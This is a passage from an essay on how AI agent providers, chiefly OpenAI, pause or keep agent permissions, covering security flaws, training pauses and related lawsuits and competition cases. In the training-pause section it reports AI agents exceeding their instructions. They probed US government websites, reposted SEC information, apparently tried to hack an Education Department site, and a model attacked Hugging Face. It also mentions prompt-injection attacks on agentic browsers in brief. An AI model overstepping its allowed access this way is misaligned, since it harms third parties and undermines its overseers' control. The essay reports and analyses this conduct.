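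Outages can look like pauses from outside. On 30 October 2026 search stopped working properly in dots and ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI's *Elevated errors with search in Dots, ChatGPT Work* listed as degraded performance. A fault a year earlier was more worrying. According to IsDown's *Codex, Connectors, Search, Agent, Deep Research, Custom GPTs, Project Sharing, ChatGPT Record* (2025), for about 21 hours agents and connectors in Enterprise and Edu workspaces disappeared or turned on even where they had been set to off. An administrator who had withdrawn the agent from a school's staff could have found it back on without changing any settings. That counts against the first premise, because withdrawing a permission is only useful if the setting holds.

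### Weaknesses repaired with the permission on

The lack of pauses is meaningful because researchers have found serious weaknesses in the agents. OpenAI has generally added protections while people continued to use the product.

OpenAI's Atlas browser is the best-documented example. Within days of its launch in October 2025, security researchers warned that malicious websites could manipulate its agent, and one company reported luring the browser to a fake login page. Axios' *OpenAI's new browser sparks privacy, security concerns* reports that OpenAI's Stuckey said his team had attacked the agent to look for faults, trained the model to ignore malicious instructions and added further safeguards. He admitted that prompt injection remained largely an "unsolved security problem" for every AI company. Atlas remained available until OpenAI replaced it ten months later.

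In July 2026, attackers could have used a phishing link to hijack the tool that businesses use to create workspace agents in ChatGPT, and then used it to create malicious agents, according to *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026). OpenAI's release notes record no suspension of the tool that summer. The desktop agent's signed-in browsing also stayed on after the attack on six AI browsers became public in July.

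Stuckey's admission makes the third premise difficult to apply to agents. Under that premise, the provider should keep a permission off until the problem is fixed, which works for a checkbox or a bad update. But nobody knows how to fix prompt injection completely, so taken literally, the premise would require OpenAI to switch off signed-in browsing indefinitely. A more workable rule would be to keep a permission off until attacks succeed rarely enough, but somebody would have to set that threshold, preferably before millions of people use the permission.

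In July 2025, Stuckey announced the end of a sharing option because people could misuse it by accident. About three months later, he defended the agent in Atlas, which had a weakness that attackers could exploit. The difference is understandable, because removing the sharing checkbox solved most of the problem and had almost no downside for OpenAI, whereas the agent was much of the reason Atlas existed.

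### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI has twice stopped research on a large scale because of safety concerns. Both times, the agents that merchants and subscribers used kept running.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development in response to safety concerns. The announcement followed a breach in July, when one of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI also put its largest training run on hold and introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber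 risks* reported that many other jobs had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems.

The next pause became public on 25 September, though OpenAI's later account in *Managing frontier AI risk* dates it from 20 September to 1 October. Hours earlier, the company had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. In one case, they posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need further pauses as AI develops.

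These pauses come closer to the third premise than anything OpenAI has done with a released agent. The company stopped, named a condition for restarting and paid for better monitoring. Its record on noticing problems is weaker, since the government-website incidents happened in the summer and the pause came at the end of September. Transluce, an outside evaluator, also said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

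OpenAI gave customers' agents new permissions during the same weeks. It added signed-in browsing to ChatGPT Work's cloud browser seven days after announcing the first pause. The second pause was still in force when it launched dots, a personal AI agent, on 29 September (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*).

This is consistent, because the paused models were newer than those in the products, and a model in training may behave in ways that a released one does not. But the pauses don't show merchants that OpenAI would be equally ready to stop agents from shopping. Halting a training run delays OpenAI's work and costs it money, but nobody outside the company has to change a checkout or explain a missing order to a customer.

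### Why there are so few pauses

The more favourable explanation is that a patch is often enough. It removes the danger and lets everyone keep the permission, so a provider that can patch quickly has no reason to pause it. The reports about Atlas and the agent builder concern attacks that researchers demonstrated or warned about, not thefts from customers. OpenAI also leaves out some risky permissions from the start, so it never has to pause them. When it let ChatGPT connect to people's bank accounts in May 2026, ChatGPT could read transactions but could not move money, pay bills or place trades.

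The less favourable explanation is that once people use a permission, the provider will repair it but seldom remove it, even when removal would be safer. The three features that OpenAI switched off or reversed fit this explanation well, because no integrator depended on them. One was a beta, one was four days old and one was an obscure checkbox. OpenAI kept expanding what agents could do in signed-in accounts even after its security chief had called the main threat unsolved.

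When a flawed permission stays on during repairs, the public sees the flaw and the patch but may not be able to tell whether a pause would have been better. Suppose the permission is worth $100,000 a day to its users, and engineers need ten days to repair the flaw. If the flaw does $20,000 of harm a day, leaving the permission on produces a net benefit of $800,000 over the ten days, and a pause would be a mistake. If the flaw does $300,000 of harm a day, leaving the permission on causes a net loss of $2 million.

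The three publicly reported weaknesses, in Atlas at launch, in the six AI browsers and in the agent builder, are also too few to settle much. If OpenAI paused a permission after 30% of such discoveries, there would still be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no pause in three. The record makes it unlikely that OpenAI pauses agents at the first sign of trouble, but we can't tell from it whether OpenAI would pause them rarely or never.

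The second explanation probably accounts for more of the difference between the checkbox and the browser, because the browser's weakness was more dangerous and had no complete fix. Whether keeping Atlas open was wrong depends on how much harm the attacks did, which OpenAI is in the best position to know.

Figures on harm would therefore be the most useful evidence. If OpenAI published how often attacks on its agents succeeded, how long each repair took and what customers lost in the meantime, outsiders could work out whether a pause would have been better. Researchers could also try variations of an old attack a month after the patch. If these still worked while the permission stayed on, it would be hard to argue that patching had been enough.

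Comparing similar flaws in products of different sizes would also help. If OpenAI paused a permission with ten thousand users but left on an equally dangerous one with ten million while patching it, and the repairs took equally long, popularity would be the most likely reason. Internal records could provide more direct evidence. If somebody at OpenAI proposed switching off the agent in Atlas in October 2025, the reasons for refusing would show whether the company was weighing the harm to users or the loss of a product.

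OpenAI could make the next case easier to judge by committing now, while few people use Wallet, to conditions for suspending purchases. For instance, it might suspend them if more than one order in 10,000 turned out to be fraudulent in any week. If the rate then reached two in 10,000 and purchases continued, no one would have to guess which explanation was right.

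## Merchants, platforms and courts that can end or preserve a permission

A promise by OpenAI to suspend Wallet purchases whenever fraud passed a set level would be worth less if somebody else could overrule it. The fourth premise is that nobody else can keep a permission alive or forbid the provider to withdraw it. Shops and platforms can, however, end a permission that the provider wants to keep. Outsiders preserve permissions less often, and in the most useful example OpenAI was the company that got its access back.

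### How a website recognises ChatGPT

To turn agents away, a shop has to know which visitors are agents. ChatGPT Work's cloud browser signs its requests using Web Bot Auth, as ChatGPT agent did. The browser computes a signature for each request with a private key held by OpenAI, which publishes the matching public key at an address on chatgpt.com. The shop fetches the public key and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes, so writing "chatgpt.com" in a request isn't enough to pass the check.

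Most shops leave this work to the companies that filter their traffic. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how to admit the browser through Akamai, Cloudflare and HUMAN, which verify the signature automatically. The shop's staff find ChatGPT in a list of known bots and choose a rule for it. Sites hosted by Vercel admit the browser without any configuration.

These lists still use the names of products that OpenAI has closed. Akamai and HUMAN call the browser "ChatGPT Agent", and Cloudflare's customers have to search for "ChatGPT Operator". A shop that blocked the 2025 agent by name has therefore probably blocked its successor too. An old rule can also admit more than the shop expected. OpenAI told website owners in its instructions that the cloud browser could not sign in or make payments at launch. A shop may have admitted it in July 2026 on that understanding,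 but by the end of August the browser could do both.

Merchants depend on an agent's provider to help them recognize it. Perplexity refused to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant in its Comet browser, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Comet runs on the customer's own computer, so its visits can look much like the customer's. OpenAI's instructions for recognizing its agents cover only its cloud browser. A shop may find it harder to spot ChatGPT's Chrome extension, which works inside the customer's ordinary browser.

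### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Amazon and United Airlines keep agents from buying on their sites. eBay's user agreement that took effect in February 2026 forbids "buy-for-me agents" without eBay's permission. Such terms bind the customer who accepted them, while a technical block stops the agent itself.

Before Perplexity released its Comet assistant, Amazon told the company that its AI products could not use Amazon's shop. Amazon then set up technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter. When these failed, it sued in a federal court in California in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent and in breach of Amazon's terms.

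The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian statute. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in damage. Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). According to Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in that case that a platform could revoke another company's access even if users had willingly shared their passwords.

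Perplexity replied that its computers had never accessed Amazon's. It also argued that any intention to open a protected page, such as the checkout, belonged to the customer who had given the instruction. If that is right, an agent may generally go where its user may go. Amazon answered that Perplexity's servers played an active part, because they directed the assistant inside the customer's account.

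On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reported. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. On this reasoning, a shop can end an agent's permission by objecting, even if the customer wants the agent to have access.

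The Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the judges followed a purchase from one computer to the next:

1. The browser on the customer's computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers reply with an instruction, such as which button to press.
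4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the customer's browser.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the customer was accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, and that a tool cannot break a law that applies to persons. They also relied on the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's interpretation might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for using an agent.

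In the latest ruling, on 10 September, the appeals court again rejected Amazon's attempt to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The suit continues in the lower court.

In ruling for Perplexity, the Ninth Circuit interpreted only two statutes, on the facts before it, and expressly left other claims open. Some commentators have read too much into the ruling. Rijo (2026), for example, wrote in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic. Wilson Sonsini lists several claims that Amazon might still try, including trespass, interference with its contracts and violation of the federal law against bypassing technical protections on copyrighted material. A footnote in the opinion, which Eric Goldman quotes in his comments on a guest post on his law blog, McCarthy's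 *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), confirms that Amazon can still regulate its own users through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore close the account of a customer who sends an agent, though it may not want to lose the customer.

OpenAI's cloud browser would probably be more vulnerable than Comet to the same suit. It runs on OpenAI's computers, which contact the shop directly, and Wilson Sonsini advises agent companies to avoid that kind of connection. A shop that told OpenAI to keep its cloud browser out could argue that its case resembled *Power Ventures*. OpenAI could reply that the user was still giving the instructions, and no appeals court has decided which argument is better. The Chrome extension looks more like Comet and may have more protection.

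The ruling is consistent with the fourth premise. It stopped Amazon from using two laws to end a permission, but Perplexity is still free to withdraw the assistant at any time, and Amazon to block the assistant if it can recognise it.

### Meta and the AI assistants on WhatsApp

OpenAI had integrated ChatGPT with WhatsApp through the interface that businesses use to message their customers. More than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there, according to OpenAI's *Continuing your ChatGPT experience beyond WhatsApp* (2025). On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to exclude general-purpose AI assistants starting 15 January 2026. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity had to leave WhatsApp, but Meta's own assistant stayed.

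ChatGPT mostly answered messages on WhatsApp, so its permission there was narrower than an agent's permission to shop. But Meta had withdrawn access from companies that had already built on WhatsApp, and merchants would face the same problem if OpenAI closed a successful checkout.

The Italian Competition Authority acted first. Its *A576* (2025) announced in December that Meta had to suspend the new terms during the authority's investigation. The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the EU, opened its own case that month. In March 2026 Meta readmitted its rivals but charged them a fee. *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain.

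On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before the October change (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta could face a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys.

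Brazil's competition authority, CADE, also upheld an order requiring access. When Meta began charging for messages sent by AI chatbots there, CADE concluded that Meta had not complied and should pay 250,000 reais a day until it did. Neither CADE nor the Commission accepted paid access on Meta's terms as a substitute for the access Meta had withdrawn.

ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July 2026 after 179 days away, but only in the European Economic Area, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. The Commission could restore ChatGPT's access to users but could not recover the conversations lost during its absence.

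Meta had argued in Brazil that chatbots could overload WhatsApp and that AI companies did not need it to compete. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected similar arguments in the full text of its decision, published in October. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta also objected that the order lets some of the world's largest companies use for free a service that other European businesses pay for.

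Meta appealed the order to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it, so the order might not stay in force. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* notes that in 2001 the court suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health within a few months, and that the Commission later withdrew it.

### Whether a regulator could make OpenAI keep a permission

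The Commission's reasoning matters to companies that open a service as an experiment, because a dominant company may have less freedom to withdraw access than to refuse it at the start. Under EU law, a dominant company that refuses to share something for the first time usually breaks the rules only if competitors cannot do without it. Steptoe explains that a regulator can find an abuse more easily when the company has already granted access and then withdraws it.

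The EU Court of Justice's 2025 *Android Auto* judgment strengthens this argument. Google had refused to admit an electric-car charging app to its software for car screens. The court held that the app's developer did not need to show that access was indispensable, because Google had built the software for other companies to use. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* applies the judgment to WhatsApp's business interface. OpenAI's plugins and merchant checkout were also designed for outside companies, so the same argument could in principle apply to them.

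A case against OpenAI would be much harder to win, however. The regulator would have to show that OpenAI was dominant, and the Commission describes AI assistants as a growing market in which small companies can still challenge large ones. It would also have to show that the withdrawal harmed competition. Suppose OpenAI let travel companies take bookings in ChatGPT, then launched its own travel service and removed theirs. That would look a lot like Meta's conduct. If OpenAI stopped all bookings, including its own, because criminals were hijacking them, the argument that it had abused its dominance would be far weaker.

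*Android Auto* also allows a company to refuse access that would compromise the security or integrity of its platform. This exception should protect most genuine rollbacks if the company can document the danger. The Commission's rejection of Meta's technical arguments suggests that a vague reference to safety would not be enough, especially if the company's own competing product remained available.

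US law matters more for Wallet, which operates only in the US, and it gives integrators less help. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against a dominant ski company that had stopped selling a joint lift ticket with its smaller rival. In 2004, the court described that case as at or near the outer limit of liability. A merchant with a contract might sue OpenAI for breach, but US courts usually award money and seldom order a company to keep running a service.

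Even a successful complaint takes time. The Commission issued its order 237 days after Meta changed its terms, though the Italian authority acted before the ban took effect. OpenAI could switch off a dangerous payment feature within minutes and defend the decision afterwards. Its main legal risk would be an order to restore the feature before fixing it.

Regulators have limited what other platforms may withdraw. Britain's regulator did so when Google planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. In July 2026 the European Commission also required Google to give rival AI assistants equal access to Android features, mostly by August 2027, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Once those measures apply, Google can't simply take a feature away from ChatGPT and keep it for its own Gemini assistant. The fourth premise is therefore weakest for a dominant platform that competes with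 its integrators. That description doesn't yet fit OpenAI's shopping products very well.

### When an agent buys after its user says stop

The law can also preserve the effects of a permission after the user withdraws it. Suppose OpenAI has introduced standing budgets, and a dot orders a family's groceries every Friday. One Friday at 9:00 the mother tells it to stop, but the software fails to register her instruction and orders $180 of food at 9:05. The shop, which has filled the same order for a year, charges her card and packs the food.

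In US agency law, a principal is someone who authorizes an agent to act on their behalf. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a principal can revoke an agent's authority at any time, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. But another business can still hold the principal to a deal if it reasonably believes that the agent has authority. For example, if a restaurant fires its chef at noon and the chef orders fish from the usual supplier an hour later, the restaurant may have to pay.

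By the same rule, the grocery shop could probably hold the mother to the order. It had received a year of similar orders through her account, and nobody had told it to expect a change. If she had emailed the shop at 9:01, it would have a much weaker claim.

Agency law may not apply to software at all. The *Restatement*'s commentary says that a computer program cannot be a legal agent and treats it as an instrument of the person using it. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Comet's assistant, though only for anti-hacking law. If the dot is just a tool, the order may count as the mother's own act, and she would have to rely on other rules, such as contract law's rules on mistakes.

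The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows contracts to be made by "electronic agents" if their actions are legally attributable to the person to be bound. It doesn't settle when an agent's action is attributable to someone who has just tried to stop it.

The mother's claim against OpenAI may be even less certain than the shop's claim against her. A company can be a legal agent, and an agent normally has to follow its principal's instructions. If a court decided OpenAI had agreed to shop for her, OpenAI might have to compensate her for the unwanted food. If OpenAI had only supplied a tool, her rights would depend more on its terms of service and consumer law.

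Payment law also sets deadlines for withdrawing permission. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payer generally cannot revoke a payment order once the payer's bank has received it. If the payment goes through the merchant, the deadline is usually earlier, when the payer consents. A payer can withdraw consent to a series of payments, which makes later ones unauthorised. But the payer and the payment company agree on how to give and withdraw consent, so telling an AI agent to stop may not count.

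US credit cards are more relevant to Wallet because it accepts only those. The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. However, it does not treat a purchase as unauthorised if the person using the card had apparent authority, the legal term for the shop's reasonable belief in the grocery example.

Courts have applied this rule strictly to human agents. In *Towers World Airways v. PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), a company gave a pilot a card to buy fuel for certain flights, and he used it to buy $89,025 of fuel for others. The federal appeals court in New York held that the company had to pay, because fuel sellers had good reason to think he could use the card. That reasoning would favour the shop if applied to the dot, but the act refers to use by a "person", and a court might decide that a dot isn't one.

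US Regulation E, which covers debit cards and bank transfers, is clearer about notice. If a consumer gives another person the means to make a transfer, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If this rule covers agents, a user who switches an agent off in ChatGPT would also need to tell the bank.

For now, Wallet avoids most of these problems by running a security check on every order. A dot that missed the instruction to stop could not get a payment token without the mother's approval. If she approved the groceries and regretted it a minute later, she would have to ask the shop to cancel. With a standing budget, a dot that missed the instruction could buy something without asking her.

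A provider that withdraws a permission from everyone can reduce these disputes by telling shops as well as users. OpenAI may not have a contact at every shop, but it could remove the public key for its cloud browser. Shops that check signatures would stop recognising the browser once their saved copies of the key expired. This would also affect agents that only read public pages, so it would suit an emergency better than a problem limited to payments.

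### When users move to a rival's agent

Other companies' agents remain available to merchants if OpenAI withdraws. Shops that have built a product feed or admitted one company's browser can serve another company's agent, sometimes with very little extra work, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol is open to other AI companies. Walmart was taking its assistant to Gemini within weeks of leaving Instant Checkout. OpenAI also turned to other channels when Meta excluded it from WhatsApp. It sent people to ChatGPT's own apps, and The Decoder reports that it has since brought ChatGPT to the messaging services KakaoTalk and Viber.

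How much withdrawing a permission achieves depends on where users go. Suppose ChatGPT's agents make a million purchases a month, and a flaw makes 1%, or 10,000, of them fraudulent. OpenAI stops all the purchases, and 60% of the million move to rival agents.

| Fraud rate among rivals | Fraudulent purchases a month after the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,200 |
| 1% | 6,000 |
| 2% | 12,000 |

In the last row, OpenAI makes its own product safer but leaves shoppers worse off overall. This is most likely if rivals share the weakness and have done less about it. Rivals would share a weakness to prompt injection, which affects every company's agents, but probably not a bug in OpenAI's login form.

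Rivals also make it easier for OpenAI to withdraw a permission, because merchants who can sell through Gemini lose less when ChatGPT stops buying. Competition therefore supports the second premise, even though it weakens the fourth. It may also discourage OpenAI from ordering a short pause, since some of the shoppers who leave will not come back.

If several companies' agents had the same dangerous flaw, the card networks might be able to stop more of the harm than any AI company acting alone, because they issue payment tokens to other companies' agents as well as OpenAI's. A network could stop issuing tokens to all the flawed agents on the same day. But an agent signed in to a shop might still use a card the customer had saved there. To block that purchase, the network would have to distinguish it from one the customer had made themselves.
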